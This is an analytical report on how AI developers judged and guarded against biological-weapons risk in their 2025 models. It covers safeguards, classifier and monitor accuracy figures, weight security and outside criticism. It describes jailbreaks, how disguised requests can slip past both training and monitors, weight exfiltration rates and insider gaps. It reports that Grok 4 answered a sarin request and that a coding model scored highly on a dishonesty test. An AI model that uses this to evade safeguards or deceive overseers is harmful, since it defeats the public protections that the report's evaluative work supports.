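The virology scores are far above the 46 percent that SecureBio measured for GPT-5's reasoning model on questions without images. The two results may not be comparable, since xAI did not state which question format it used and the test is easier as ordinary multiple choice. The expert figure also comes from the full test, which includes images. Still, nothing in these results suggests that Grok 4 knew less virology than the models OpenAI was treating as High.

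xAI nevertheless rated the overall risk of malicious use as low. It pointed out that a high score shows more capability to assist with weapons, "not necessarily increased risk", and relied on its safeguards to keep the risk down. These included instructions telling the model to refuse harmful requests, as well as filters on all its products for requests about biological and chemical weapons. The company did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities, arguing that governments restrict both the information and the materials.

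### A rule with no capability threshold

Grok 4 received no designation partly because xAI had no capability levels to assign. Under the Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) published the same day as the model card, a model is acceptable for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test. xAI worked with SecureBio, RAND and other specialists to identify the five steps toward a weapon that its filters cover, which range from planning an attack to laboratory methods.

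This approach has some merit, because a company that always blocks dangerous answers has less need to know exactly how good those answers would be. Anthropic and OpenAI spent months trying to establish whether their models were dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, whereas xAI's rule requires a low answer rate whatever the model can do.

However, the rule's value depends on how well the safeguards are tested, and a 5 percent answer rate can still let a persistent attacker through. If 20 reworded requests each had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried them all would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). xAI's framework does not specify whether the limit applies when users try to jailbreak the model. It also has no capability threshold above which a stronger model must meet a stricter standard.

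xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, had come closer to setting a threshold, giving 15 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test as a possible example. The best models had already scored 35.4 percent by January, so the 15 percent figure may have been meant for models with their safeguards on, since refusals would lower their scores. The August version dropped the example.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticized xAI for relying on safeguards without reporting any attempt by red-teamers to break them. According to the post, Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at launch and still answered a direct request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin after xAI had announced the new measures. The model later refused. One such request proves little about the whole system, but it shows that xAI's published answer rates of 0 to 1 percent on harmful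 queries did not cover every obvious case. xAI also measured those rates on a broad set of criminal requests and did not report a result for the restricted biology queries covered by its release rule.

The same post describes another of xAI's new limits, a maximum dishonesty rate of 50 percent on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, the company released a coding model with a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern for a coding product, although the framework contained no such exception.

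xAI did begin to publish more regularly. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes input filters for biological and chemical weapons requests, its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses CBRN capabilities, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on biological and chemical capabilities and safeguards.

### Meta and the open-weight developers

In June 2025, Ho and Berg surveyed what eight developers had published about their biological tests. Anthropic had disclosed the most, followed by OpenAI and then Google DeepMind, whose tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro were mainly multiple choice. Meta reported that it had tested its open-weight Llama 4 models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. It gave no details except that the work included red-teaming. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, the French developer Mistral or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek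 had run biological tests.

DeepSeek is in that last group, which qualifies Barak's comparison. A developer can document how it built a model and how well the model performs without reporting whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies for severe risks from advanced models by December 2025, including Meta and xAI but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. In July, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assessed seven kinds of risk, including biological and chemical risks. The assessment shows that such work was under way in China, but it does not replace a developer's report on its own product.

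These developers all released models without a precautionary designation, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Their reasons for not making one were very different.

| Developer and model | Published evidence on biology | Conclusion about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Question sets, red-teaming and summaries of outside tests | Below the alert threshold |
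| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Scores for a version trained to be harmful | Below High |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Scores on question sets, six weeks after release | Expert-level knowledge, with no threshold to compare it against |
| Meta, Llama 4 | A statement that it had run tests | No detailed result |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral | None found by June 2025 | None found |

Only Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in the first two rows, reported finding a model to be below a defined level of danger. Both companies said what their findings were based on, so others can dispute them. A developer that publishes nothing may have found no danger, found some and did not disclose it, or never looked, so its silence is not evidence that the model is safe or dangerous.

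Ho and Berg warned that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because worrying results create extra work before a release. The precautionary decisions of 2025 probably strengthened that incentive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took on burdensome safeguards after publishing inconclusive results, while a company with no published tests and no threshold never had to explain why it could not rule out a danger.

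The gap matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall after release. Some of the best public evidence on the biological abilities of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models came from OpenAI, which compared them with gpt-oss, rather than from the companies that built them.

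## The safeguards the designations brought and what they cost

A jailbreak or theft of the weights would defeat a model's refusals, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added measures to stop dangerous answers from reaching users and described how they protect the weights.

All three companies assumed that a novice would need help many times over a project lasting months, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little use. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards on one question after another. OpenAI also made these its main concern. Anthropic did not try to stop Claude Opus 4 from giving out single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

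### Blocking answers and watching accounts

The classifiers that Anthropic added for Claude Opus 4 are separate language models that check the user's messages and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of its models into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and permissible ones that were still related to the threats it was concerned about. It then trained the classifiers on artificial prompts and answers generated for each category. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold is broader, and Anthropic said it was considering extending them to some of the other weapons the threshold covers.

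Real-time classifiers have to be fast and use little compute. Anthropic also ran slower, more accurate monitors over conversations afterwards, within limits set by its privacy and data retention rules. These monitors cannot stop an answer, but they show how often the real-time classifiers miss something harmful or block something harmless. The company paid outside researchers for universal jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and worked with contractors who searched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks in circulation. Anthropic could use a language model to write many variations on a new jailbreak, then train a classifier to block them. It aimed to do this within days or weeks, depending on how severe the jailbreak was.

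OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories:

- weaponisation, which is help with hardly any legitimate use, such as evading the checks on DNA orders;
- high-risk dual use, which is help that would meaningfully assist someone to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine;
- low-risk dual use, which is general scientific explanation.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for weaponisation and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. Two automated checks also ran on every conversation, covering the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology, and a reasoning model then assigned that material to a category, which determined whether the user could see it.

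OpenAI also scanned conversations for people trying to make a biological threat. Experts helped review suspicious accounts, and the company could ban the owners or, in extreme cases, notify the police. It tested this process by running two days of its own red-teamers' traffic through the enforcement system. Every tester active on those days was placed in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them all. That is a good result, but testers hired to request dangerous material all day are easier to spot than an attacker who spreads requests over months and several accounts. OpenAI said it had measures against repeat offenders but did not report a test of them.

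OpenAI also offered GPT-5 through its API, which developers use to build models into their own products. This raised a further problem because the users are the developers' customers, and OpenAI may not know who they are. OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole product. It could also ask developers for payment or identity details and hold back answers until its monitor had checked them. OpenAI screened conversations for biological and chemical risk even for business customers with agreements under which it did not keep their data.

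Google DeepMind limited how much each person could use Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which slows down anyone trying to extract a long series of answers. An automated system also reviewed usage afterward and flagged possible misuse. Human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, then read the flagged exchanges, and the company could disable an account after their review.

Outside testers found weaknesses in these kinds of protection, which the developers say they fixed or were working to fix.

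### How much the layers catch

OpenAI published the most figures. It first measured how often training alone produced a safe answer, without a monitor. One set of prompts came from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who had been trying to break ChatGPT agent. The other resembled real traffic, but OpenAI had filtered it heavily to leave mainly weaponisation and dual-use requests. The table combines OpenAI's July results with those it added in August.

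| Model | Safe answers to the experts' prompts | Safe answers to filtered, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.779 | 0.905 |
| o3 | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| ChatGPT agent | 0.879 | 0.969 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.936 | 0.968 |

o4-mini would answer about 22 of every 100 expert prompts unsafely, and ChatGPT agent about 12. In July OpenAI compared the agent only with o4-mini. According to the August figures, o3 would answer about 17 unsafely, so the agent's improvement over o3, the closest earlier model, was about half its improvement over o4-mini. GPT-5's reasoning model would answer about 8 unsafely, but the experts had aimed their prompts at ChatGPT agent, which may make the test harder for the agent than for GPT-5.

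The monitors are there for the answers that training does not prevent. On OpenAI's test set, the reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that really are harmful. For every 100 harmful exchanges in a set like this one, the monitor would:

- flag 84 and miss 16;
- wrongly flag about 46 harmless exchanges as well, since 84 is 64.7 percent of 130.

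Some harmful exchanges might never reach the reasoning monitor. The topic classifier in front of it had a recall of 0.960, so it missed 4 percent of conversations about biology. If it missed harmful ones at the same rate, 96 out of 100 would reach the monitor, which would flag about 80.

These numbers can't be reliably combined, because they come from different test sets and the layers may not fail independently. A disguise that gets a request past the model's training may well get it past the monitors too. If training lets 12 unsafe answers through, the monitors would reduce the successes to between two and three of the original 100 prompts only if they still stopped 80 percent of those answers.

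OpenAI deliberately filled the monitor's test set with hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and exchanges on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use, so none of these counts describes ordinary traffic. The monitor for o3 had caught 98.7 percent of the conversations that red-teamers flagged in April, but the lower figure in July does not show that OpenAI's monitoring got worse, because the company chose the examples differently. Recall is probably higher than 84 percent for unsophisticated users who ask directly, though it could be lower for skilled attackers who find new ways to disguise their requests.

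Precision is even harder to transfer, because it depends on how common harmful conversations are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every million biology conversations are harmful, and that a monitor catches 84 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. It would block about 8 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, a precision of under 1 percent. That is far below 64.7 percent, but the monitor would wrongly block a biologist only once in 1,000 conversations. The share of harmless conversations blocked is therefore the figure that matters to scientists, and OpenAI published it in neither system card.

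OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5 without retesting them. This shortcut is defensible because the monitors check for dangerous content regardless of which model wrote it. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 in a new way, to give the most helpful answer its safety policy allowed instead of either complying fully or refusing. A model trained this way may give more partial, borderline answers than its predecessors, and borderline answers were among the cases marked as difficult in the monitors' test set.

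### The price for scientists and other users

OpenAI wrote that it had favoured catching dangerous exchanges over avoiding false alarms, so its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. It expected its policy to err more often by refusing harmless questions than by answering harmful ones.

During OpenAI's own testing, sixteen red-teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates who were looking for jailbreaks also flagged 25 cases in which the agent seemed unnecessarily conservative in safe conversations about biology. The testers were qualified to judge what is safe, but these cases don't show how often a working biologist would have the same experience, because the testers were deliberately asking about dangerous subjects and OpenAI did not say how many harmless questions they had asked.

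False alarms are only part of the burden. A vaccine researcher's request for detailed help with modifying a virus falls into OpenAI's category of high-risk dual use. Even a monitor that never made a mistake would block the answer, and the block would count as a success in the precision figure. The loss may be considerable, because the abilities that would make a model useful to an attacker, such as giving practical advice on a failed experiment, also make it useful in an ordinary virology laboratory.

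Trusted access is meant to solve this problem by giving vetted users a less restricted model. At launch, Anthropic described a working system in which it could exempt organisations from some of the classifiers if it had an established relationship with them and had checked their legitimacy, basic security and record of following its usage policy. Anthropic continued to monitor exempted organisations and could switch the classifiers back on. These conditions are sensible, but a newly founded laboratory or an independent researcher would find them harder to meet than an existing customer with a track record.

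OpenAI's programme was still unfinished when the company released GPT-5. In July, three weeks before the release, OpenAI said it was "building" the programme for customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences, and it used the same word at the release. Approved users would receive detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but not help with weaponisation. Until the programme was ready, the restrictions on GPT-5's reasoning models applied even to the customers it was meant to exempt. An attacker who joined or hacked an approved organisation would get past most of the protections, but OpenAI considered this risk minimal because of its vetting.

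Anthropic's classifiers had a narrower target, and the company expected them to block only a small part of its traffic by mistake. It said it had greatly reduced such mistakes between the research stage and the finished product. It acknowledged that the classifiers might occasionally interfere with legitimate questions, but gave no rate in its announcement or the accompanying report. The classifiers also use computing power on top of what the model needs. Anthropic called the extra amount "moderate", again without a figure.

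OpenAI did not report its computing costs, but the design of its safeguards suggests that it tried to limit them. Running a reasoning model over every message would be expensive, so the cheaper topic classifier runs first. That classifier had a precision of 0.737, so about 26 of every 100 conversations it passed on were not about biology. Each such error uses some computing time and perhaps causes a short delay, and the user may never notice it.

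Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests. On an automated test of how well a model follows instructions while remaining safe, it scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind counted unnecessary refusals as failures to follow instructions, so they probably explain some of the drop. Meanwhile, the rate of text answers that broke content policy fell by 16.3 points. These tests cover subjects such as hate speech, harassment and medical advice, so the drop in instruction following can't be attributed to the biological safeguards. The results show that Deep Think was more restrictive in general, but not how much the biological precaution added.

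Users also gave up some privacy. Under all three systems, automated programs examined conversations, and at OpenAI and Google human reviewers might read the ones that looked suspicious. A scientist who studies dangerous pathogens for legitimate reasons is more likely than most users to be flagged, and could lose their account if a reviewer misjudges the work.

### Protecting the weights

Classifiers and bans don't stop someone who has a copy of the weights. Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 new security controls as part of ASL-3. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. Staff computers run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra review. Anthropic described many of these measures as standard practice at other security-conscious organisations.

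Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which are very large files. It considered this control more experimental. If a model's weights filled one terabyte, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days, which gives the security team far longer to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so it was not claiming this level of protection for the launch of Claude Opus 4.

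In its policy, Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security. The company reported 5.2 percent, including employees in "security-adjacent" roles.

Google DeepMind did not have to tighten its security for Deep Think. Its framework required SL2 for the biological critical capability level, and the company said its protections already met that standard. SL2 is the second of five levels that the research organisation RAND defined for protecting model weights, and it is meant mostly to stop opportunistic attackers. Anthropic's baseline standard, ASL-2, has a similar aim, but for a comparable biological threshold Anthropic required a stronger defence, against organised criminals and corporate spies.

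### Anthropic's late change to the insider rule

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves ASL-3 had to stop. It called the change "a minor revision" to a footnote. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

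The term "sophisticated" insider is misleading because the definition depends on access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. A "basic" insider is an employee with no such access. ASL-3 therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how many people the exclusion covered, because the policy does not define "systems that process model weights". If the phrase covers only a small team that administers the servers, the change is minor, as Anthropic said. If it includes most researchers who run experiments on the company's models, the exclusion covers a large part of the technical staff. Critics also pointed out that criminal hackers often take over an employee's account. Anthropic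 still promised protection against organised cybercrime under ASL-3, but a company that is not secure against its own engineers may not be secure against a gang that has stolen an engineer's password.

Anthropic partly addresses the point about hackers by requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, so a single stolen account should not be enough. This control would also hinder a dishonest engineer acting alone, whether or not the policy requires it. When it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said it would continue to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

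Anthropic justified the change by arguing that theft contributes little to the danger at this threshold, which concerns amateurs. Amateur terrorists are unlikely to recruit an Anthropic engineer, but they could still get the weights if an engineer stole them to sell or to embarrass the company and they then spread. Anthropic's own report on the protections explains that stolen weights would allow the prolonged, unmonitored use that is central to its threat model. The policy excludes the most capable state and criminal groups because the model should not add meaningfully to the harm they can already do, but there is no reason to assume the same of an insider such as a software engineer.

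The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and had lowered it in order to launch. The public record doesn't show whether they were right. Anthropic may have complied throughout, because its policy allowed temporary measures if a model needed ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready. These measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, had to give the same level of assurance. The policy also permits amendments if the board approves them and the company publishes them before they take effect. Anthropic recorded this amendment in its public log, alongside the earlier wording.

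Even some critics thought the weaker rule posed little practical danger for Claude Opus 4. They worried more about later models, because the same security standard would apply to every model up to the next threshold, and more capable models would be worth more to a thief. Anthropic could have answered much of the criticism by publishing how many employees were in the excluded group.

### OpenAI's unstated claim about security

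Once OpenAI treats a model as High, its framework requires High security controls as well as safeguards against misuse. OpenAI wrote that it had activated "the associated safeguards" for ChatGPT agent, but did not say whether these included security that met its High standard. The system card has one short passage on security, which lists access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and dedicated security teams. The passage on security for GPT-5, published three weeks later, was almost identical.

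On a charitable reading, OpenAI did mean to claim compliance. It named security among the protections that supported its safety argument, and said its security measures further reduced the risk that someone would steal a version of the model without refusals. The public account summarized an internal Safeguards Report and left out details that might help attackers. After considering that report, the Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risks.

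A company has good reason to keep the details of its security secret, but saying that it meets the company's own standard would not help a thief. Google DeepMind named the security level it had reached, and Anthropic went through its standard criterion by criterion. OpenAI probably believed that it met its High standard, since its advisers had approved the release. An explicit claim would have been hard to check, because the standard is loosely worded and outsiders cannot inspect the controls, but it would have committed OpenAI to a position that an auditor or a later leak could contradict.

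## How outside researchers and critics judged the decisions

Outsiders had to judge the designations mostly from the companies' own documents, and few did so in detail. Those who did generally thought Anthropic and OpenAI were right to add safeguards. They disagreed more about what the tests had measured and how binding the companies' commitments were.

### Weak evidence and a sound decision

In June 2025, Ho and Berg concluded that the developers' tests "do not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT). They also thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, though the two conclusions seem to contradict each other.

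Both can be true because, as Ho and Berg saw it, a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model above the threshold would score high on a virology test 95 percent of the time, and a model below it 60 percent of the time. The table gives the chance that a model is above the threshold, before and after the test.

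| Chance before the test | After a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

In the first row, a high score is weak evidence, raising the chance only from 10 to 15 percent. But 15 percent is far above the 2 percent at which safeguards became worthwhile in the earlier example, so the developer should still add them. With a low score, the chance would have fallen below 2 percent, and the developer could have released the model as usual.

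In the second row, a person who starts at 1 percent stays below the 2 percent line even after a high score, so that person could accept everything Ho and Berg wrote about the tests and still reject their conclusion. The defence of ASL-3 therefore depends partly on how plausible AI-assisted bioterrorism by amateurs seemed before anyone ran the tests, and Ho and Berg found it plausible.

Ho and Berg judged only Anthropic's decision, because they published before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and Google released Deep Think. Their reasoning would also support OpenAI's and Google's decisions, since the evidence for those was no more conclusive. But it doesn't show that the safeguards went to the most dangerous models. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but pointed out that nobody knew how it would do in Anthropic's planning trial. They thought tests by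 outside bodies might deserve more trust, but those bodies often can't get access to a model before its release.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, took the Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent decisions as a sign that "dual-use risks are evolving faster than evaluation frameworks can capture". The decisions do show that the tests had fallen behind the models. They are weaker evidence that the danger had grown, because Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that they did not know whether it had.

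In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman criticised developers for clearing earlier models, including o3, without good evidence. On that view, the precaution was late rather than premature.

In August, Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that the companies had changed their argument for why their models were safe. Until May they had argued that the models lacked dangerous capabilities, and now they argued that safeguards would contain those capabilities. If so, a weak safeguard matters more than it used to, because the company no longer claims that the model would be harmless without it. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their defences against misuse were robust, though not a complete safety case. He was more worried about theft of the weights and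 about future AI systems acting against their developers' intentions.

### Hands-on skill and equipment

Sceptics object that written tests miss obstacles that would stop an attacker, such as lacking the physical part of tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg called this part "somatic", and neither a question set nor a written plan can measure it.

An attacker also needs a laboratory, and virologists whom Ho and Berg quoted described suitable ones as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed". Another expert they quoted, Norwood, accepted that AI could help with design but argued that "you cannot get away from the need for iterative testing" in the real world. Ho and Berg presented these as objections to claims about AI-driven biological risk in general, not as responses to the 2025 designations.

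They gave several answers:

- Expert virologists do not seem to regard physical skill as much more important than the other obstacles.
- Some unwritten knowledge is not physical, such as knowing why a culture has probably failed, and models now do well on tests of it.
- Quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories, legally or otherwise.
- A well-equipped laboratory may not even be necessary.

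The point about access is of limited help because many people with access to a virology laboratory are trained virologists, whereas the thresholds concern novices. It applies best to people in between, such as students or junior technicians with a basic scientific education and access to a laboratory. Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions both include such people.

Another answer is that automation may reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in *First Key Update*, an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, that cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers, can shorten some experiments from months to hours. They added that people are still essential for overseeing and carrying out the work.

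A model can give a large uplift even if the sceptics are right about the physical barriers. In an invented example, an attacker must get the knowledge, the bench work and the materials right, with independent chances of 10, 5 and 20 percent, so the attack succeeds 1 time in 1,000. A model that raises the first chance to 40 percent makes success four times as likely, or 1 in 250. If the bench work and materials were easier, at 50 and 80 percent, the same fourfold uplift would raise the overall chance from 4 to 16 percent. That increase of 12 percentage points is 40 times the 0.3 points added in the first case.

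The objection is therefore strongest against claims about how much harm a model would do. It applies directly to the definition Google DeepMind adopted in September 2025, which refers to additional expected harm. It is weaker against Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, which refer to how much a model helps, unless the physical barriers are so high that no advice could get a novice past them.

Nobody had established that by mid-2025. Ho and Berg thought that answering the sceptics would require trials in a physical laboratory, which they suggested developers might run every six months or so rather than for every release. They warned that a trial may overestimate the danger if the task is too simple or if participants are given a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. It may underestimate the danger if it is too short or its volunteers are less determined than a terrorist. They suspected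 that such proof might be too much to demand before a company takes precautions.

### Precaution as the norm

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for treating ChatGPT Agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran wrote that this showed "the kind of precautionary approach that is essential" for emerging technologies. She wanted it to become standard practice among developers and in universities.

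She praised the decision and the plan but left open whether the safeguards would work. She asked how well OpenAI's sorting of biological content would withstand jailbreaks and how the company would vet researchers for its trusted access programme. She also asked how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop someone trying to misuse the system, which she considered perhaps the most important question. OpenAI's published tests partly address jailbreaks, but the access programme was unfinished, so her question about vetting had no answer yet. Only months of use could show how fast OpenAI catches a patient attacker, and outsiders would depend on the company to report it.

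Some supporters of the Claude Opus 4 decision argued more generally that a company that may soon need a safeguard should put it in place now. They reasoned that no one knows in advance exactly when a model will become dangerous, and that safeguards take time to build and correct. They also considered acting too late the worse mistake, because a company can relax unnecessary protections but can't recover stolen weights. They thought Anthropic might well find that the model had not needed ASL-3, and said in advance that returning to a lower standard would not make the original decision foolish.

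The earlier table supports them on that last point. If a company adds safeguards whenever the chance of danger is 15 percent, about 85 percent of its designations will cover models that were below the threshold. The policy would be working as intended, even though critics could call each of those designations a false alarm. If a company's precautions always turned out to be necessary, it would probably be waiting too long to take them.

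The "soon means now" argument is weak because it has no natural stopping point. It implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and deep research should already have had the stronger safeguards, given the companies' warnings in February 2025. A supporter could accept that conclusion or add a limit based on cost, which would mean comparing *p* × *H* with *C* again.

The argument also depends on companies relaxing protections they no longer need. Announcing weaker safeguards against biological weapons does little for a company's reputation, and Google DeepMind kept its biological safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro after finding that the model was below the alert threshold. If companies add precautions but never remove them, every false alarm burdens scientists permanently, which is a reason to choose the trigger more carefully than "soon" suggests.

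### Promises the companies could change

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, critics accused it of dropping a promise. The company had committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It was now using ASL-3 protections, but its policy did not describe the ASL-4 safeguards in any detail.

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic but was not speaking for it, called the accusation false. He said the policy did specify thresholds for the next level, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both. At least one person who had repeated the accusation then withdrew it and apologised.

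The two sides were partly talking about different things, because "defining ASL-4" can refer to several parts of the standard.

| Part of ASL-4 | Did the 2023 promise cover it? | Position when Claude Opus 4 was released |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Yes | Defined for biology as CBRN-4 |
| Tests that warn of the threshold | Yes, before training an ASL-3 model | Absent from the policy, though the system card reported some |
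| Safeguards | Arguably | Left for a future update |

Hubinger was right about biology. His other example is weaker, because AI R&D-4, which covers models that can do a junior researcher's work, required only ASL-3 security despite its number. The critics were right that the 2025 policy contained less than Anthropic had originally promised.

However, Anthropic had openly recorded that it was dropping the promise in October 2024, seven months before the release, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't fall neatly into numbered levels. In one later version of the policy, it wrote that it was still "working on defining" any thresholds that would require ASL-4. It is therefore more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise than that it broke it in May 2025.

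That distinction does not satisfy critics who think a promise is worthless if the company can withdraw it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy again in 2026, a commenter in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The best reply is that Anthropic wrote the 2023 policy before anyone had tested a model like Claude Opus 4, and that following an outdated plan would not make anyone safer. Amendments also need the board's approval.

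A change looks like learning from experience if it is made well before a promise falls due, with a reason that outsiders can assess, and more like avoiding the promise if it is made only days before. The October 2024 revision is closer to learning, and the narrowing of the insider rule eight days before the release is closer to avoidance.

The precautionary label also raised the question of whether treating a model as ASL-3 brings the same duties as finding that it belongs there. Under the policy in force in May, Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice, or if it had "surpassed" the threshold and had both the ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment of whether it needed more. Read literally, neither condition covers a model whose status is undetermined. The instruction to "act as though" such a model has passed the threshold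 brings it under the second condition, and Anthropic carried out the follow-up assessment when it ruled out ASL-4.

The immediate duties are the same whether a designation is precautionary or confirmed, but the label could still matter for promises that depend on a threshold having been reached. Anthropic could have told its critics that it had never "reached" ASL-3 and so did not have to define ASL-4, but a spokesperson instead called the 2023 policy outdated.

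All three companies also left themselves room to relax their safeguards if competitors don't adopt similar ones, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic might lower its requirements in a similar situation, but would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind describes its measures as recommendations for the industry and says its own adoption may depend on whether others follow them.

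These clauses have some justification, because safeguards on one model prevent less harm if an attacker can get the same help from an unprotected model. But if every developer follows this reasoning, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. The release of Grok 4 in July 2025 had shown that the situation was plausible.

Anthropic loosened its commitments further in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the new policy turned some of the company's earlier unilateral commitments into recommendations for the industry. It kept a commitment to maintain at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. The critics had been right that Anthropic's promises could change, but the safeguards it had introduced with Claude Opus 4 remained in place under the new policy.

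### Marketing and regulation as motives

A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises the product's power, and alarming claims can encourage rules that are harder on smaller rivals. Few named critics accused developers of these motives over the biological designations of 2025, and the best-known accusations concern other decisions. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Too Dangerous* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" over its warnings about Claude Mythos, a 2026 model with strong hacking abilities.

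Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She made the criticism in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, which concerns the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy. She thought the company had focused on future catastrophes since its first policy and neglected the harm its products could already do. That criticism would apply to ASL-3, although she did not single out the Claude Opus 4 decision.

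Khlaaf also dismissed a separate Anthropic safeguard, a classifier for nuclear weapons questions, as "security theater". She argued in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* that a model trained without nuclear secrets can't reveal any. This argument is harder to apply to biology, because much of the relevant science is in open journals and models already outperform specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments, the kind of advice the biological safeguards are meant to restrict.

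Anthropic's conduct gives some support to the accusation of marketing. Kaplan's interview with TIME made the product sound more frightening, and more impressive, than the system card did.

However, a company interested only in publicity could have made the claim without taking on the burden of the safeguards. OpenAI, a direct competitor with less of its reputation tied to caution, reached a similar decision two months later. Both companies also stated in their system cards that they had not shown the danger to be real, an admission that seems ill-suited to publicity. None of this proves that they had no interest in publicity, and a company can take a sensible precaution and still welcome the attention. Regardless of the developer's motives, experiments are needed to determine whether a model helps novices.

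### How official reports described the decisions

The International AI Safety Report gave the most widely shared official account of the decisions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the UK's AI Security Institute helps to provide its secretariat. The report's advisory panel includes representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The report summarises research without recommending policy, so it did not judge whether the companies had decided correctly.

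In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had established that its models were dangerous, and they described Google's case separately, as an early warning. They called the evidence on biological risk "limited and contested" and noted that many studies had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated.

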